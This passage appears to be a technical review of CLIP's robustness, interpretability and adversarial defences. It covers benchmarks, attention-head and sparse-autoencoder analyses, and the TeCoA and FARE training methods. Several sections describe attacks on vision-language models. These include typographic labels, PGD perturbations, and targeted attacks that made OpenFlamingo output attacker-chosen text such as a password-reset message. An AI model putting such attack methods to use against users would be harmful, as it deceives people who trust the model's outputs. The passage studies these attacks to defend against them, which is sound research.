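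*From What to How* (2025) used a different kind of test, measuring how well a model's score for a class separates real members of the class from misleading images. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen real member scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading image. CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers did, but it did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with written words in the image. Some of the misleading images came from an existing catalogue of dataset artefacts, so the choice of test images may again have influenced the ranking.

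The evidence doesn't support calling either kind of model more robust to backgrounds in general. Each depends on regularities in its training data, and a test built around one model's mistakes tends to make that model look worse.

### Word order and composition

In all of these tests, CLIP has to name one object. A caption can also describe who does what to whom, and "a dog chases a man" has the same words as "a man chases a dog".

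*Winoground* (2022) tests this with 400 sets, each containing two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. Let $s_{ij}$ be the model's similarity score for image $i$ and caption $j$, where matching numbers belong together. The model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image score if it picks the right image for both captions:

$$\text{text: } s_{11}>s_{12},\; s_{22}>s_{21}\qquad \text{image: } s_{11}>s_{21},\; s_{22}>s_{12}$$

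The group score requires all four comparisons to be correct. Random scores would pass the text and image tests 25% of the time each. They would pass the group test one time in six, because both correct image-caption pairs must score higher than both wrong ones, and only 4 of the 24 orderings satisfy that.

On the pairs whose images came from the same series, people had a group score of 91.3% and CLIP had zero. On pairs with symbolic images, people scored 92.9% and CLIP 3.6%, far below chance. CLIP's group score on the symbolic pairs was low because its image score was also only 3.6%, although its text score was 39.3%. If one image is more similar to both captions than the other image is, the model can't choose the right image for both, however well it represents word order.

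These subsets have only about 20 to 30 items each, and Winoground tests more than grammar. People scored only 41.2% on the pairs that depend on pragmatics, or implied meaning. A separate analysis, cited in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), found that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced a larger and more specific test, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), on which several models scored at or below chance. In its word-order tasks, as described in *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023), the model must pick the true caption from five options, four of which are scrambled versions of it, so chance is 20%. One version shuffles the nouns and adjectives, another shuffles all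 the other words, a third rearranges groups of three words, and the fourth rearranges the words within each group.

CLIP's training does little to teach it word order. The model learns to match each image to its caption from among those in a batch. The other captions rarely contain the same words in a different order, so knowing which words are present is usually enough to identify the right one.

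But ARO's scrambled captions also have a flaw, because "grass the on sleeping dog a" is obviously wrong without any picture. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found such biases in every composition benchmark they examined. Models with no access to the image beat the best vision-language models. A developer could therefore improve a model's score by teaching it which sentences sound natural. For their replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, they used a large language model to write wrong captions that are fluent and sensible, then filtered the items to reduce any remaining clues in the text. On SugarCrepe, methods reported to improve composition helped much less than their published scores suggested.

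Winoground's design avoids this shortcut. Each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other, so a model that uses only the text would score the same caption higher for both images and fail.

The dispute over Winoground since 2025 concerns its scoring. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) proposes a measure called GroupMatch, which asks whether the right overall pairing has the highest total similarity. With two images and two captions, that means

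$$s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}.$$

Suppose a model gives $s_{11}=0.31$, $s_{12}=0.30$, $s_{21}=0.25$ and $s_{22}=0.26$. It passes the text test but fails the image test, because caption 2 is closer to image 1 (0.30) than to its own image (0.26), so its group score is zero. It passes GroupMatch because the correct pairs sum to 0.57 and the swapped pairs to 0.55. The generally higher scores for image 1 raise both sums equally.

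The new measure detects knowledge that the old one misses, but random scores would pass it half the time instead of one time in six, so results on the two measures aren't comparable. It also relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the images, which someone searching a photo library doesn't know. The paper also describes a method that repeatedly updates the model on the test items, using the model's own matches as training labels instead of the correct answers. This produced record results on Winoground and two similar benchmarks, and also improved the results of a model that generates text. These records show that a model's embeddings contain more information about composition than earlier scores implied, but they are weaker evidence about how the unmodified model behaves in ordinary use.

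### The April 2026 audit

By 2026, developers could choose encoders newer than CLIP, or versions of CLIP with adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered by small computed changes that make them misleading. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any of these handled difficulties that don't depend on such changes better. It covered 22 models: four standard CLIP models, six adversarially trained ones ("robust CLIP", trained with either the FARE or TeCoA method), and four each of SigLIP2, PaLiGemma2 and BLIP2.

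The audit used three kinds of difficult image. The first was typographic attacks, in which a written word misleads the model. These included photographs of objects with physical labels attached (the RTA-100 dataset) and images with digital text added. The second was unedited photographs from ImageNet-A, about 90% of which people recognise. The third was generated pictures of animals. A genetic algorithm repeatedly altered and recombined the prompts, such as one for green dogs wearing clothes and stretching on a foggy day, and kept those whose pictures most often fooled a classifier.

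Adversarial training lowered CLIP's scores on ImageNet-A and RTA-100, where Robust CLIP scored 34.2% and 31.6%. Standard CLIP did poorly on the generated animals, scoring 38.3%. SigLIP2 did best in nearly all the classification tests.

Jia and colleagues conclude that protection against computed perturbations doesn't carry over to natural difficulties. Taori and colleagues found much the same for ImageNet models six years earlier, which makes the result more credible. The reason for SigLIP2's lead is harder to establish, because the model differs from CLIP in both training data and loss. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied data explains the lead, but they didn't run a controlled comparison like the one Fang's team used to separate such causes.

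The generated images also call for some caution. The algorithm selected prompts because their pictures caused errors, and when asked for a strange scene, an image generator may draw an animal that people would also struggle to name. The algorithm checked that each picture still matched its intended animal, but it used CLIP's similarity score for this check.

The audit also covered segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to an object, and visual question answering. SigLIP2 was again the most stable. Added text hardly affected BLIP2's segmentation, but the segmentation was poor overall. In question answering, the CLIP encoders fed a separate answering network that used an older type of text encoder, while the SigLIP2 results came from PaLiGemma2, which has a modern language model. Differences between those systems may therefore have little to do with how well their image encoders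 handle misleading pictures.

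## Looking inside CLIP: neurons, attention heads and sparse features, 2021–2026

Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, its researchers offered an explanation for why a written word in a picture can change the model's label, based on examining the image encoder one neuron at a time. A neuron here is a single channel of a layer, and its activation is a number that rises when the image contains certain patterns.

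### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. A "Spider-Man" neuron, for example, responds to spiders, the comic-book hero and images of the word "spider". The paper calls these neurons multimodal, although they are in the image encoder, which receives written words only as pixels.

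To find out what a neuron responds to, the researchers looked at the dataset images that activated it most and at artificial images optimised to activate it as strongly as possible. They also turned English words into images and recorded which ones had the strongest effect. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the remaining 6% had no clear meaning. The encoder they studied most was a ResNet, so these figures don't describe CLIP's transformer versions.

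A neuron's strongest activations show only part of its behaviour. Goh and colleagues hand-labelled about 650 images across the full activation range of a neuron they named after Donald Trump. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. Another neuron responded to both "terrorism" and "Islam", which shows that such associations can reflect prejudice.

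Many concepts have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron, although CLIP could often recognise a photograph of the city. They also found a single neuron that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

### Why a paper label changes the answer

CLIP's label scores depend on the image embedding, which the neurons in the last layers determine. If someone sticks a note with the word "iPod" on an apple, the word activates neurons that a photograph of an iPod would also activate, and this raises the score for "iPod". The apple activates other neurons, but the word can affect the scores more. In an example that The Decoder reproduced, CLIP labelled such an apple an iPod.

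Goh and colleagues measured how often these typographic attacks succeed by printing a text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the top label to the target label. The word "trash" made a classifier built on CLIP's activations choose "waste container" 95.4% of the time. "Shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, and "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5%. The text changed only 7% to 9% of the pixels.

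These success rates are for selected words, so they aren't typical. The team found some of the words by searching the class names for effective attacks, and others by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and adding a row of dollar signs to the photographs made CLIP label 36.4% of them as piggy banks. The neuron's behaviour predicted a working attack, which supports the explanation. It doesn't prove that this neuron was the cause, because the text could also have affected the label through other neurons.

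### Writing the embedding as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied CLIP's transformer encoders and took attention heads as their units. Their method relies on the residual connections, which make the summary token's final vector the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added. A projection matrix $P$ then maps this vector to the image embedding:

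$$M(I)=P z_0+\sum_{l}P\,a_l+\sum_{l}P\,m_l$$

Here $z_0$ is the summary token's starting vector, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention step and the feed-forward network of layer $l$ add to it. The attention step is itself a sum over heads $h$ and tokens $i$, so each head and patch has its own contribution:

$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_{i}^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the summary token to token $i$, $z_i^{l-1}$ is that token's vector from the previous layer, and $W^{l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. A normalisation step before the projection rescales the vector by an amount that differs between images. The method records this amount for each image and includes it in $P$, so the parts still add up to the embedding.

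A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the score for any text is the sum of a contribution from each part. Suppose CLIP has to label a landbird in front of water. With two heads and two patches, the (invented) contributions to the "waterbird" score minus the "landbird" score might be as follows.

| | Bird patch | Water patch | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object head | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
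| Location head | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Patch total | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The total is positive, so CLIP wrongly answers "waterbird". The patch totals form a heat map that traces the error to the water, and the head totals trace it to the location head. Mean-ablation replaces a head's contribution with its average over many images. If the location head's average is 0.01, replacing its 0.05 with that average lowers the total to −0.02, and CLIP answers correctly.

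Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average, to measure how much different parts of CLIP's image encoder directly affect its output. In ViT-L, a large version of the encoder, replacing the direct contributions of all the feed-forward networks lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the direct contributions of attention in all but the last four layers also made little difference, so they concentrated on the 64 heads in those four layers. The earlier layers still matter indirectly, because they produce the vectors that the late heads use.

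### Describing heads with text

The contributions lie in the space that images and texts share, so text embeddings can describe them. The algorithm, TextSpan, starts with a pool of 3,498 image descriptions, which the researchers obtained mostly by prompting ChatGPT. For one head, it works like this:

1. Record the head's contribution for many images.
2. Compute the dot product of each contribution with each description.
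3. Select the description whose dot products vary most across the images.
4. Subtract that description's direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions, and repeat.

The subtraction prevents the algorithm from repeatedly choosing near-synonyms. For one head in ViT-L, the top descriptions were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", which suggests the head deals with shape. Other heads produced lists of colours, numbers or places. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that lay along its 60 chosen descriptions, and mean-ablated everything else, accuracy was still 72.8%. Descriptions from the ChatGPT pool did better than common English words or random directions.

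Some heads had no clear role. The top five descriptions for one of them included a police car, Laos and a desert sandstorm. The pool of descriptions may lack one that fits such a head, or the head may have a role only in combination with others.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions were useful on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They used the descriptions to identify the heads associated with locations, then mean-ablated those heads without further training. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result. The figures are percent accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

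| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads (best of five tries) | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

In ViT-L, accuracy on landbirds over water rose by 25 points, while accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings changed by one point or less. The random control raised accuracy on landbirds over water by ten points, but it was the best of five attempts, which makes it a demanding comparison. The gain was much smaller in ViT-H, the largest encoder. Removing the location heads from ViT-H also lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water from 69.8% to 62.3%, so those heads had carried useful information too. The method also requires someone to know in advance that the background is the problem.

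The patch totals also worked well as maps of where an object is. They classified 75.2% of pixels correctly on an ImageNet segmentation test, compared with 69.2% for the gradient-based relevance method of Chefer and colleagues and 65.7% for raw attention. There is more reason to think these maps are faithful to the model's computation than most, because their values add up to the actual attention contribution. Accurate segmentation alone would only show that they are plausible.

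### Switching off the heads that carry written text

TextSpan's top five descriptions for one attention head were all of single letters. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such heads and tested whether they cause typographic errors.

They first trained linear probes on the summary token at every layer, using ImageNet photographs with the name of a wrong class printed on them. A probe for the object improved gradually from layer to layer. A probe for the printed word did poorly in the first half of the network, then improved sharply and ended above 99%. To find the heads responsible, the team added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell there:

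$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

where $A_t(x)$ is the summary token's attention to patch $t$ of photograph $x$. If the summary token gives 0.1 of its attention to itself, 0.6 to the text and 0.3 to the rest of the picture, the photograph adds 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, to the head's score. In ViT-B, a few heads scored far above the others, all in the second half of the network, and the word probe improved only after the layers that contain them.

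Measuring attention can't establish that these heads cause the errors, so the team changed it directly. They set the share of attention that the summary token gives to itself to chosen values and rescaled the rest. In the example above, raising that share from 0.1 to 0.9 would cut the attention to the text from 0.6 to about 0.07. Raising the share weakened the attacks and lowering it strengthened them, which is the causal evidence that the 2021 study of neurons lacked.

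The defence, Dyslexify, goes through the heads from the highest score down. It sets a head's contribution to the summary token to zero if this improves accuracy on attacked images. It stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row without improvement. It zeroed the contributions of at most about a tenth of the heads in any encoder. On ImageNet photographs with added words, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points across five encoders.

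Hufe and colleagues also compared Dyslexify with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains an extra token for CLIP's text encoder. These are the accuracies for ViT-L, in percent.

| Test set | Original | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (attacked) | 54.4 | 62.2 | 71.0 |
| Disentangling (attacked) | 50.6 | 82.8 | 60.6 |
| PAINT (attacked) | 61.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
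| Food-101 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Aircraft | 36.4 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The attacked images in this table are photographs of real writing, whereas the team chose the heads using words added by computer, so the defence carried over to a different kind of image. Neither method is better throughout. Dyslexify needs no gradient-based training, but Defense-Prefix was 22 points ahead on one of the three attacked sets.

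In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, text added to the images reduced accuracy by up to 22 points, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.3 points. Dyslexify suits this task because the diagnosis shouldn't depend on writing in the image, but it would remove an ability that a model needs to recognise shop signs or documents. It also protects only the summary token. Many LVLMs also use CLIP's patch vectors, which still contain the text.

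Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around Dyslexify, because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written words. An attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, much as Goh's team searched through class names. How well Dyslexify would hold up against such a search is unknown.

### Sparse autoencoders

A head can carry many concepts at once, and a neuron can respond to unrelated ones. Concepts such as San Francisco may correspond to directions in the embedding space that don't match any single neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such directions. It converts an embedding $z$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from them:

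$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(z-b)\big),\qquad \hat z=W_{\text{dec}}f+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, scaled to length one, and $b$ is a learned offset. A common training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

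Suppose an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the offset is zero. It can reconstruct the embedding (3, 4) perfectly either by activating the first two features at 3 and 4, with a penalty of 7λ, or by activating only the third at 5, with a penalty of 5λ. If embeddings in that direction are common, training therefore favours a separate feature for them, even though the space has only two dimensions.

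Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, trained one SAE on both the image and text embeddings of CLIP. They used the TopK variant, which has no penalty term and keeps only the $K$ largest activations, setting the rest to zero.

The features have no names after training. A researcher usually looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and names whatever they have in common. To check on a large scale whether a feature stands for a single concept, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a MonoSemanticity score. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, in which a pair counts for more if both images activate the feature strongly. The score runs from −1 to 1. Yan and colleagues instead compare the $m$ inputs that activate a feature most with $m$ random ones:

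$$I=\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{S^{+}_{ij}}{S^{-}_{ij}}\right)-1$$

The mean covers all pairs of different inputs. $S^{+}_{ij}$ is the similarity between two of the top inputs, and $S^{-}_{ij}$ is the similarity between two random inputs. If these are 0.6 and 0.4 for every pair, the value is 0.5, so the top inputs are 50% more similar to each other than random inputs are. By measures of this kind, SAE features were purer than CLIP's own coordinates.

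Both scores rely on another model to measure how similar images are, so they can be misleading. If a feature responds to snow but all its top images show polar bears, it will get a high score with the wrong label. A feature like the Spider-Man neuron could get a low score despite having one clear concept, because a photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" look very different.

Steering means changing a feature's activation and observing what happens to the output. To move feature $j$ from $f_j$ to a new value $f_j'$, one adds the difference along its direction $d_j$:

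$$z'=z+(f_j'-f_j)\,d_j$$

Setting $f_j'$ to zero removes the feature, and a high value strengthens it. Adding only the difference preserves the part of $z$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Joseph and colleagues (2025) steered CLIP's vision transformer with SAEs, and Hufe and colleagues list this work among the defences against typographic attacks. Steering can also test whether a feature is labelled correctly. If a feature does represent "written text", suppressing it should weaken those attacks and leave most other answers unchanged.

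### The gap between image and text embeddings

Naming a direction in CLIP with text assumes that images and texts really share one space. They share its coordinates, but Liang and colleagues showed in 2022 that image and text embeddings often occupy separate regions of it. A simple measure of this modality gap is the difference between their average embeddings over $M$ pairs:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}z_{\text{img},i}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}z_{\text{txt},i}$$

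CLIP's contrastive loss does little to close the gap between image and text embeddings. If one coordinate is 0.5 for every image and −0.5 for every text, it changes every similarity by −0.25, for matching and mismatched pairs alike. The loss depends only on the differences between similarities in a batch, so this coordinate doesn't affect it.

A caption can therefore be the closest text to an image and still be far from it, and a feature may be active almost entirely for one kind of input. TextSpan avoids part of this problem because it ranks descriptions by how much a head's output varies along them, and an offset that all images share doesn't vary.

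Yan and colleagues measured how far each coordinate $d$ of CLIP's embedding belongs to images or to text:

$$R(d)=\operatorname{mean}_{i}\,\frac{u_i}{u_i+v_i}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the absolute values of the coordinate in the image and text embeddings of pair $i$. A score near 1 means that the coordinate is large mainly for images, and a score near 0 means that it is large mainly for texts. They called coordinates more than one standard deviation above the average score image-dominant, those equally far below it text-dominant, and the rest cross-modal. The texts that most activated one text-dominant coordinate were about affectionate couples, but most of its top images contained a lot of red, so someone who saw only the images would have named it differently from someone who saw only the texts. Before calling a feature shared, researchers should at least check that it responds to the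 same thing in images and texts.

Yan and colleagues argue that some information, such as repeating textures, belongs naturally to images, and some, such as emotional tone, to language. They don't regard the gap as a defect, and they use the separation to edit models.

### Names, repeated runs and baselines

Names assigned after the fact are easy to overrate, because TextSpan always returns the best description in its pool, even when none fits, and people are good at finding something in common among twenty pictures. A name is more credible when it predicts the result of an intervention. Goh and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on neurons they had linked to emotion words. They gave CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron for a word, and confirmed that the word's score went up. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) similarly reports that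 changing the multimodal neurons of a language model that receives images could remove concepts from its captions.

Newer work traces whole chains of features. In their 2025 survey, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, still described finding the circuit for a particular task as an open problem in multimodal models. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, attempted it with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of a feed-forward network from its input, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. The effect of a feature with activation $a_s$ on a later one with activation $a_t$ is estimated as

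$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

Ding and colleagues used 269,610 icons to trace these links backwards from abstract labels such as "angry". Colours and shapes dominated the early layers, and objects such as fire came before the abstract concept. The route was different for icons made of written words, which agrees with the evidence from attention heads. They also report that interventions confirmed the role of the intermediate features.

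Their naming procedure is less convincing. It correlates each feature with concepts that a language model marked as present in the icons, then discards any name whose concept is absent from the icon under study. A feature that responds to both red things and circles is therefore called "red" whenever the icon contains no circle. This filtering is part of the reason the names always fit the icon.

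Another objection is that a different training run might produce different features. Goh and colleagues noted that chance plays a part in which people get their own neuron, and Trump was the only person for whom they found one in every CLIP model they examined. Training an SAE adds more randomness. Its loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so two runs can reach similar losses with different dictionaries. Steering can show that a feature from one run affects the output, but not that the feature would appear in another run. Checking that requires training several SAEs on the same activations and counting the features that recur. The evidence for attention heads is stronger on this point, because heads are part of CLIP itself and Hufe's procedure worked on all five encoders.

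Weak baselines can also make a feature look more specific than it is. Yan and colleagues tested their groups by deleting coordinates from CLIP's embedding and training a classifier on the rest. Deleting the 426 image-dominant coordinates lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, but deleting 426 random coordinates lowered it to 75.7%, so only 0.7 points of the loss were specific to the group. For text classification, deleting the 554 text-dominant coordinates lowered accuracy by 1.0 point more than deleting 554 random ones. They also call cross-modal features the majority, but only 44 of the 1,024 coordinates in this test belong to that group.

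## Adversarial images and robust training, 2021–2026

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. For images, researchers usually limit how much each colour value can change. A digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets each number rise or fall by at most 4. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and changes of 4/255 as something a user might notice when looking closely.

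### Finding the worst change

For an image $x$ with correct answer $y$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the model's loss the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

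$$x\leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal L)\big).$$

The sign of the gradient gives the harmful direction for each colour value, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection moves any value that exceeds the limit back to it, so if a step would raise the red value in the example above to 125, the projection sets it to 124. PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the model's weights.

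Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss raises it by roughly $\varepsilon\sum_i|\partial\mathcal L/\partial x_i|$. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1 and an average gradient size of 0.001 (an invented figure), a limit of $\varepsilon = 4/255$ would allow the loss to rise by about 2.4. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, that rise divides the probability by about 11.

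Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model gets right under every allowed perturbation. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run an attack and count the images that the model still gets right. The attack may miss perturbations that would fool the model, so the measured figure is an upper bound, and a weak attack makes it too high. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) measured the same convolutional network's robust accuracy as 38.7% against five steps of PGD, 32.3% against 100 steps, and 26.4% against AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

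### Transformers against convolutional networks

Two papers from March 2021 favoured transformers. According to Vatsa and colleagues, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* that transformers had a slight edge over ResNets and could outperform them with enough training data. Shao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, also found transformers more robust, and less sensitive to fine, high-frequency noise.

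Bai and colleagues objected that these comparisons were unequal. The default comparison was between a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters and a transformer with about 86 million, and the models often differed in training data, training length and image augmentation. Bai's team instead compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, DeiT-S was still more accurate, at 22.1% against 17.8%, but both models scored zero at a limit of 4/255.

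They then gave both models adversarial training, in which every training step first attacks the model and then updates its parameters $\theta$ on the attacked images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The table gives the results at 4/255 as percentages. ReLU and GELU are activation functions, which each network applies to its intermediate values. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while GELU is smooth.

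| Model | Ordinary accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

Replacing one activation function removed the transformer's advantage. Training choices also explained its lead against attacks that paste small textured patches onto the image. DeiT-S at first scored 47.7% and the ResNet 19.7%, but the ResNet reached 52.4% when trained with two of the transformer's augmentation methods.

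The two training procedures were still not identical. Adversarial training of DeiT-S failed until Bai's team introduced data augmentation gradually, and with the ResNet's settings DeiT-S scored only 31.9% against 100-step PGD. The experiment shows that a convolutional network can match a transformer when each has suitable settings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture and covers only one pair of fairly small models.

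Bai and colleagues did find that DeiT-S was better on unfamiliar images that no attacker had altered, and they credited self-attention. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, replied that this comparison had handicapped the transformer by cutting its training from 300 epochs (passes through the data) to 100 and dropping some of its usual training techniques. They kept each model's standard training, added newer convolutional networks, and found no clear winner. In one test, they joined a handwritten digit to a photograph so that either was enough to classify the pair. Both kinds of network relied on the digit. Randomizing the digits reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing, but randomizing the photographs left it above 95%.

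Pinto's main tests concerned distribution shift and spurious cues, so they don't settle the question for adversarial perturbations. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), a follow-up to Bai's study, attributed transformers' performance on unfamiliar images to several design features other than self-attention. For adversarial images, Bai's scores of zero at 4/255 matter more than the ranking because they show that neither architecture protects a model without robust training.

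### Captions and answers under attack

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open version of Flamingo with a CLIP image encoder. They were concerned with honest users who ask a model about a picture that someone else has altered. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct caption, and a targeted attack raises the probability of a text $\hat y$ chosen by the attacker:

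$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\sum_{t}\log P(\hat y_t\mid \hat y_{<t},\,x+\delta)$$

They scored captions with CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with human captions and gives rarer sequences more weight. Scores start at 0, and good models can exceed 100. At a limit of only 1/255, the outcome on 100 photographs depended heavily on how long the attack ran.

| Attack steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted attacks that succeeded |
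|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

A test that stopped after ten steps would have suggested that targeted attacks on this model don't work.

In the larger experiments, which used 500 steps, the CIDEr score on COCO photographs fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Human captions randomly assigned to the wrong photographs score about 3.0. Accuracy on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at 1/255. Longer target texts were harder to produce. At 1/255, "Please reset your password" appeared in 51.7% of outputs, but a sentence about side effects of vaccination appeared in 4%. At 4/255, the figures were 100% and 83.8%.

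### TeCoA: training against labels written as text

Most defences retrain only CLIP's image encoder, because many LVLMs use it. Mao and colleagues introduced the first widely used one, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023 to protect CLIP as a classifier. TeCoA trains on images with adversarially altered pixels, whereas the earlier MANGO trained a fusion encoder on noisy embeddings.

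Ordinary adversarial training would teach the encoder to sort attacked images into numbered classes. According to the review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), this breaks the alignment between images and text that lets CLIP recognise new categories. TeCoA therefore writes each label as a sentence $t_k$, such as "a photo of a dog", and keeps the text encoder $\psi$ in the loss. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder and $f_k(\phi,x)=\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))$. Schlarmann and colleagues write the objective as

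$$\min_\phi\sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{f_{y_i}(\phi,z)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(\phi,z)}}$$

where $z$ is the attacked version of training image $x_i$, $y_i$ its correct class and $K$ the number of classes. The encoder learns to keep even the worst version of a dog photograph close to the dog sentence and away from the others.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. First, the sentences cover only ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the embeddings of images of anything else. Their version of TeCoA, trained at 4/255, lowered accuracy on unaltered images in a dataset of car models from 77.9% to 37.9%. Second, cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length, so if training changed an image's embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the loss would stay the same. But an LVLM passes the unscaled vectors to its connector, which was trained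 on vectors of the original lengths.

### FARE: staying near the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE, short for Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings, which uses neither labels nor text. A frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, supplies the target:

$$\min_\phi\sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

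The new encoder has to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the old encoder gave the clean one. In the example above, the change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a loss of 3² + 4² = 25. Since the allowed perturbations include no change at all, a small loss guarantees that clean images also keep nearly their original embeddings. The connector and the language model then receive vectors close to those they were trained on, so a developer can replace the encoder in a finished LVLM without changing anything else.

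For classification, the researchers proved a bound. The cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most

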